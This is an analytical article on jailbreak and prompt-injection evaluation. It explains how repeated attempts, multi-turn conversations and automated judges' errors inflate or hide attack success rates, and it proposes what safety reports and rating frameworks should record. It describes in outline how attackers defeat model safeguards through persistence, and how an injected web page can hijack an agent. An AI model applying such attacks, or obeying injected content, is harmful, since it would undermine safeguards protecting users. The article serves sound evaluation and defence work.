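A fixed list of prompts with one reply each is easy to rerun on the next model. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, contrasts such benchmarks with open-ended red teaming, in which testers search for failures and change their tests as they find new attacks. Red teaming is better for discovering weaknesses but doesn't show how common they are, so someone who wants to rank 20 models has a good reason to prefer the fixed list. However, a model can do well against the known attacks on a list and badly against new ones, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 system card warns that such lists can provide "a false sense of security".

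Fixed prompt lists help explain why evaluations leave out adaptive attacks, but they are a weaker explanation for the lack of repetition, since a tester could send each prompt 100 times. Cost is probably the larger obstacle. Sending 1,000 prompts 100 times each produces 100,000 replies, all of which need judging. Testing an agent costs even more, because each attempt is a whole task.

The tester can save money by stopping at the first success, but this mostly helps with weak models. With a limit of 200 attempts, the tester makes two attempts on average if each has a 50% chance of success, but about 181 if each has a 0.1% chance. Models with the strongest safeguards are therefore the most expensive to test properly.

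Another reason is how evaluators imagine attackers. Sending thousands of variations on one target takes little skill once a program exists to generate them, but VentureBeat associates it with a nation state, and a single attempt with a naive attacker. An evaluator who makes the same association and rules expert attackers out of scope can easily exclude persistent amateurs by accident.

Developers may also expect to ban people who keep trying. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic says it monitors Claude Code for malicious activity and intervenes on accounts when necessary. The card's tests don't include those interventions, so it gives no estimate of how many attempts a real customer could make before losing access.

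Account bans are much less useful against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim, whose agent reads a web page the attacker has poisoned. That may be one reason tests for prompt injection now commonly include repeated attempts. Even a low single-attempt success rate can matter, because one page can reach many agents. If an injection works 0.2% of the time and 10,000 agents read the page, it hijacks about 20 of them without the attacker retrying.

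### One attempt and best of many

"Attack success rate" can refer to the rate for one attempt or the rate for the best of many attempts. These measure different things, and a larger sample does not make them comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken confusing the two to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

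The main example is a published comparison of two methods for jailbreaking Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. The newer method succeeded on 89% of requests and the older one on 31%. But the older method got only one reply per request, while the newer one got 392 and kept the most promising. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. A fairer test would have given the older method 392 attempts as well.

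The newer method varied the model's sampling settings, particularly the *temperature*, which controls how readily the model picks less probable pieces of text. Its inventors concluded that some settings made the model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, with 100 requests, 49 settings and 49 replies for each combination of request and setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 success rate rose with temperature.

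This can happen because the average chance of success may stay the same while the chances become more even across requests. As the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost no chance gained a small one, which adds up over repeated attempts.

An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks had allowed each about 50 attempts but gave the unaltered requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, 50 times each, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others below 60%.

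The 83% is good evidence that many jailbreaks owe much of their success to the number of attempts, but it is much weaker evidence of danger. The researchers used a temperature of 2.0, far above typical settings, and a different judge from the earlier study. Many of the requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and the researchers found that answering only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules.

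The number of attempts can also change which attack ranks higher. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares an attack that repeatedly rewords a request with one that wraps it in a story. On Vicuna, a small open model, rewording had a success rate of 64% with five searches, while the story attack had 32% with one reply. When both attacks were limited to five replies and rewording had a single search, the story attack led by 66% to 16%. The researchers changed the number of searches and the number of replies together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the reversal.

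### How a judge's mistakes add up

The same researchers also tested plain repetition at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, collected 100 replies to each, and used three automated judges to identify which requests had succeeded at least once. One researcher read the replies informally.

| Judge | One reply per request | Best of 100 replies |
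|---|---|---|
| Looks for the absence of refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 80% |
| Language model applying written criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading by an author | not done | about 42% |

When Llama 2 gave a single reply to each request, all three judges found no unsafe replies. With repeated attempts, the strictest judge and the human reader both found that the model's safeguards failed on roughly half of the requests. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is small, so the percentages don't carry over to current models, but they show that a model can pass a single-attempt test and still fail often under repeated attempts.

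The 100% in the first row is mostly an error. Some replies were incoherent text that contained words from the request and no refusal. The same judge was even more misleading about an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Averaged across three models, it counted 96.0% of those attacks as successes, while the strictest judge counted 2.7%. In 31 of 50 final replies, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English.

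Repeated attempts make at least one such error more likely. If the judge wrongly counts a fraction $f$ of failed replies as successes, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $k$ replies is $1-(1-f)^k$. The table assumes that no attack really succeeds.

| Failed replies the judge wrongly passes | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
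| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63% |
| 2.3% | 2.3% | 21% | 69% | 90% |

The last row uses the error rate of the judges in FAR.AI's tests. A judge that wrongly counted 0.7% of replies as successes could produce the 50% result for Llama 2 without any real successes. The informal reading makes this unlikely, since the reader largely agreed with the strictest judge about which requests had succeeded. However, that reading was one person's opinion, with no fixed criteria.

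Strong safeguards make this problem worse. If one reply in 1,000 is a real success and the judge wrongly counts 1% of the rest as successes, about ten of every eleven recorded successes are false. Missed successes matter less when attempts are repeated, because the attacker usually gets another chance to produce one that the judge recognises. A tester using many attempts should therefore prefer a judge that rarely counts failures as successes, even if it misses some real ones.

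A judge's mistakes are rarely independent. A judge that misclassifies one kind of reply will probably do so again for the same request, so errors may be concentrated in a few goals rather than spread across all of them. An attacker who selects replies by the judge's own score has the opposite effect, because this favours replies that the judge overrates. The most reliable remedy is to have a person check each goal's recorded success and let the attempts continue if it is false. For 50 goals, that person would read dozens of replies rather than 5,000.

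Judge errors can distort comparisons even with one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly passes. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one model's replies, it reports 60%. If the figures are 76% and 16% on the other's, it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet one of them appears much safer.

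### Retries and longer conversations

Many reports of "persistent" attacks describe *multi-turn* attacks rather than retries. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker sends a series of messages in one conversation, each building on the model's earlier replies. A retry starts a new conversation without those earlier messages. An attacker can combine the two by opening ten conversations of five messages each, which makes ten attempts and 50 queries.

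In a May 2026 study, described in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Cisco tested 15 closed models with single-message and multi-turn attacks. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, about 18% of single-message attacks and 73% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. The multi-turn success rate was about nine times the single-message rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at nearly 25%, and for Anthropic's models the rate rose from a few percent to between 11% and 16%. But multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single-message ones against all three of Amazon's Nova models. Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high single-message rate and the lowest multi-turn rate of all the models tested, about 8%.

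The falling rate in the Nova results must reflect a different kind of test from simple repetition, because the share of goals achieved at least once can't fall as attempts are added. A conversation gives the attacker time to build a false context, but it also gives the model more evidence of the attacker's intent. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model. An evaluator has to test both repeated attempts and conversations, because the results of one can't be used to estimate the other.

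Turning on reasoning for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its multi-turn rate from 88%. Help Net Security adds that American and European frameworks call for testing against attacks but don't specify whether to use single messages or conversations. A developer could presumably meet such a requirement with whichever test its model handles better.

VentureBeat's example of persistence against an OpenAI model also confuses multi-turn attacks with repeated attempts. In an outside test of GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn attacks. This is a serious weakness, but the test didn't measure how often attacks would succeed with 100 separate retries.

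### When large attempt counts mislead

A high success rate after 200 attempts may describe an attack that a well-run service wouldn't allow. If the operator bans an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker would need about 40 accounts to make 200 attempts. The success rate within five attempts (ASR@5) is then the better guide to what an ordinary customer with one account could do.

Measuring success only after many attempts can hide differences that matter when a ban limits attackers to a few. In Anthropic's computer-use test, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the first attempt 28.4% of the time in standard mode and 14.2% with extended thinking. After 200 attempts, both rates were 85.7%. A reader who saw only the 200-attempt rates would conclude that extended thinking made no difference, although it halved the success rate on the first attempt.

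A single success may not help an attacker much. If a project needs 20 correct answers and each takes 100 attempts on average, the attacker has to make about 2,000 attempts. They also have to recognise which answers are correct, which may take the expertise they lack. By contrast, someone who hijacks an agent to make a payment needs to succeed only once and can see the result. Rohin Shah made a related point when he told WIRED that published jailbreaks of Gemini were not all equally severe.

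These objections are reasons to report results for small numbers of attempts as well as large ones, and to say how much an attacker gained from a success. Results for large numbers of attempts still belong in the evaluation because some attackers can get around a ban or never face one.

### What a sound report would contain

Ulurmak and Kurban list six things a safety test has to specify before anyone can interpret it: what counts as harmful, what access the attacker has, how many attempts are allowed and when they stop, how the judge scores replies, how often the model refuses harmless requests, and the exact version and settings of the system. Tests involving persistent attackers need to specify some further detail.

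The success rate should appear at several attempt counts, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which the tester fixes beforehand. A tester who sees the whole curve first can pick whichever point supports the desired conclusion. For unguided retries, one long run is enough to fill in the shorter ones. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a goal succeeded, the estimated chance that $k$ attempts would include at least one success is

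$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

If three of 100 attempts succeed, an attacker with ten attempts has an estimated 27% chance of succeeding at least once. This method of estimation doesn't work for a guided search, because later attempts depend on earlier ones, so the tester has to record which attempt succeeded first.

These calculations are possible only if the report gives the number of successes for each goal, not just an average. With those counts, other researchers can also use a method like SABER to forecast the results of more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues often could not repair other people's comparisons because nobody had kept such detailed records.

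Evaluators should also compare each attack with the unaltered request, using the same number of attempts. If a jailbreak succeeds on 60% of goals in 50 attempts and the unaltered request succeeds on 55%, the jailbreak has added very little. Evaluators should report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack, and whether a person confirmed the successes.

To relate the test to real conditions, the tester should also record how many queries the system blocked and whether a safeguard classifier or the model itself blocked them, since operators base bans on blocked queries. The cost per success should list model charges separately from the cost of accounts and any expert labour. The report should also state whether bans and rate limits were active. If they weren't, the tester can still estimate their effect by calculating how many accounts the attack would have used up under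 a stated rule.

### Cost rankings and the draft rating framework

FAR.AI's leaderboard, which ranks models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, comes closer to this standard than most. A price combines the chance of success and the number of attempts in one figure that a non-specialist can understand. FAR.AI also published its judges' error rates. A universal jailbreak has to work on most of a domain's requests, so an occasional false success can't make a jailbreak count as universal.

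The prices don't include replacement accounts, however, and the tests don't include guided search. A single figure is also easy to overstate. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the group's press release, says in its subtitle that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". That is true of universal jailbreaks but not of plain repetition, which produced one recorded success against GPT-5.6 Sol. The release describes the minimum standard that FAR.AI published with the leaderboard more cautiously, saying that a model that fails it is open to publicly documented attacks but that passing doesn't make a model secure.

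The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, proposed a different kind of measure in November 2026. Its draft framework rates individual jailbreaks after someone has found them. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, it covers only safeguards against cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

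- Capability gain is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools.
- Capability scope is how many kinds of cyberattack it works for.
- Ease of deployment runs from a jailbreak that an expert has to steer to one that a novice can run automatically.
- Ease of discovery runs from a jailbreak that takes heavy spending on model use, special access or special equipment to one that anyone can look up.

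In the framework, capability gain limits the overall rating, which addresses the objection that a successful attack may be of little use. The framework also separates the skill needed to find a jailbreak from the skill needed to use it, a distinction that success rates don't capture.

The four scores give an operator much less information about persistence. None of them is a success rate, so a jailbreak that works every time and one that works once in 50 attempts could receive the same rating if a program can make the retries. Ease of discovery partly reflects cost, but combines it with access and equipment. A patient amateur with a few thousand dollars and an insider with special access could therefore produce the same score, although an operator would need different defences against them.

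The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then. The draft resembles one that Anthropic published earlier in 2026, when it restored access to Claude Fable 5. Both measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. As those tools improve, the same jailbreak will get a lower score, so a falling average rating over several years wouldn't show that safeguards had become harder to break.
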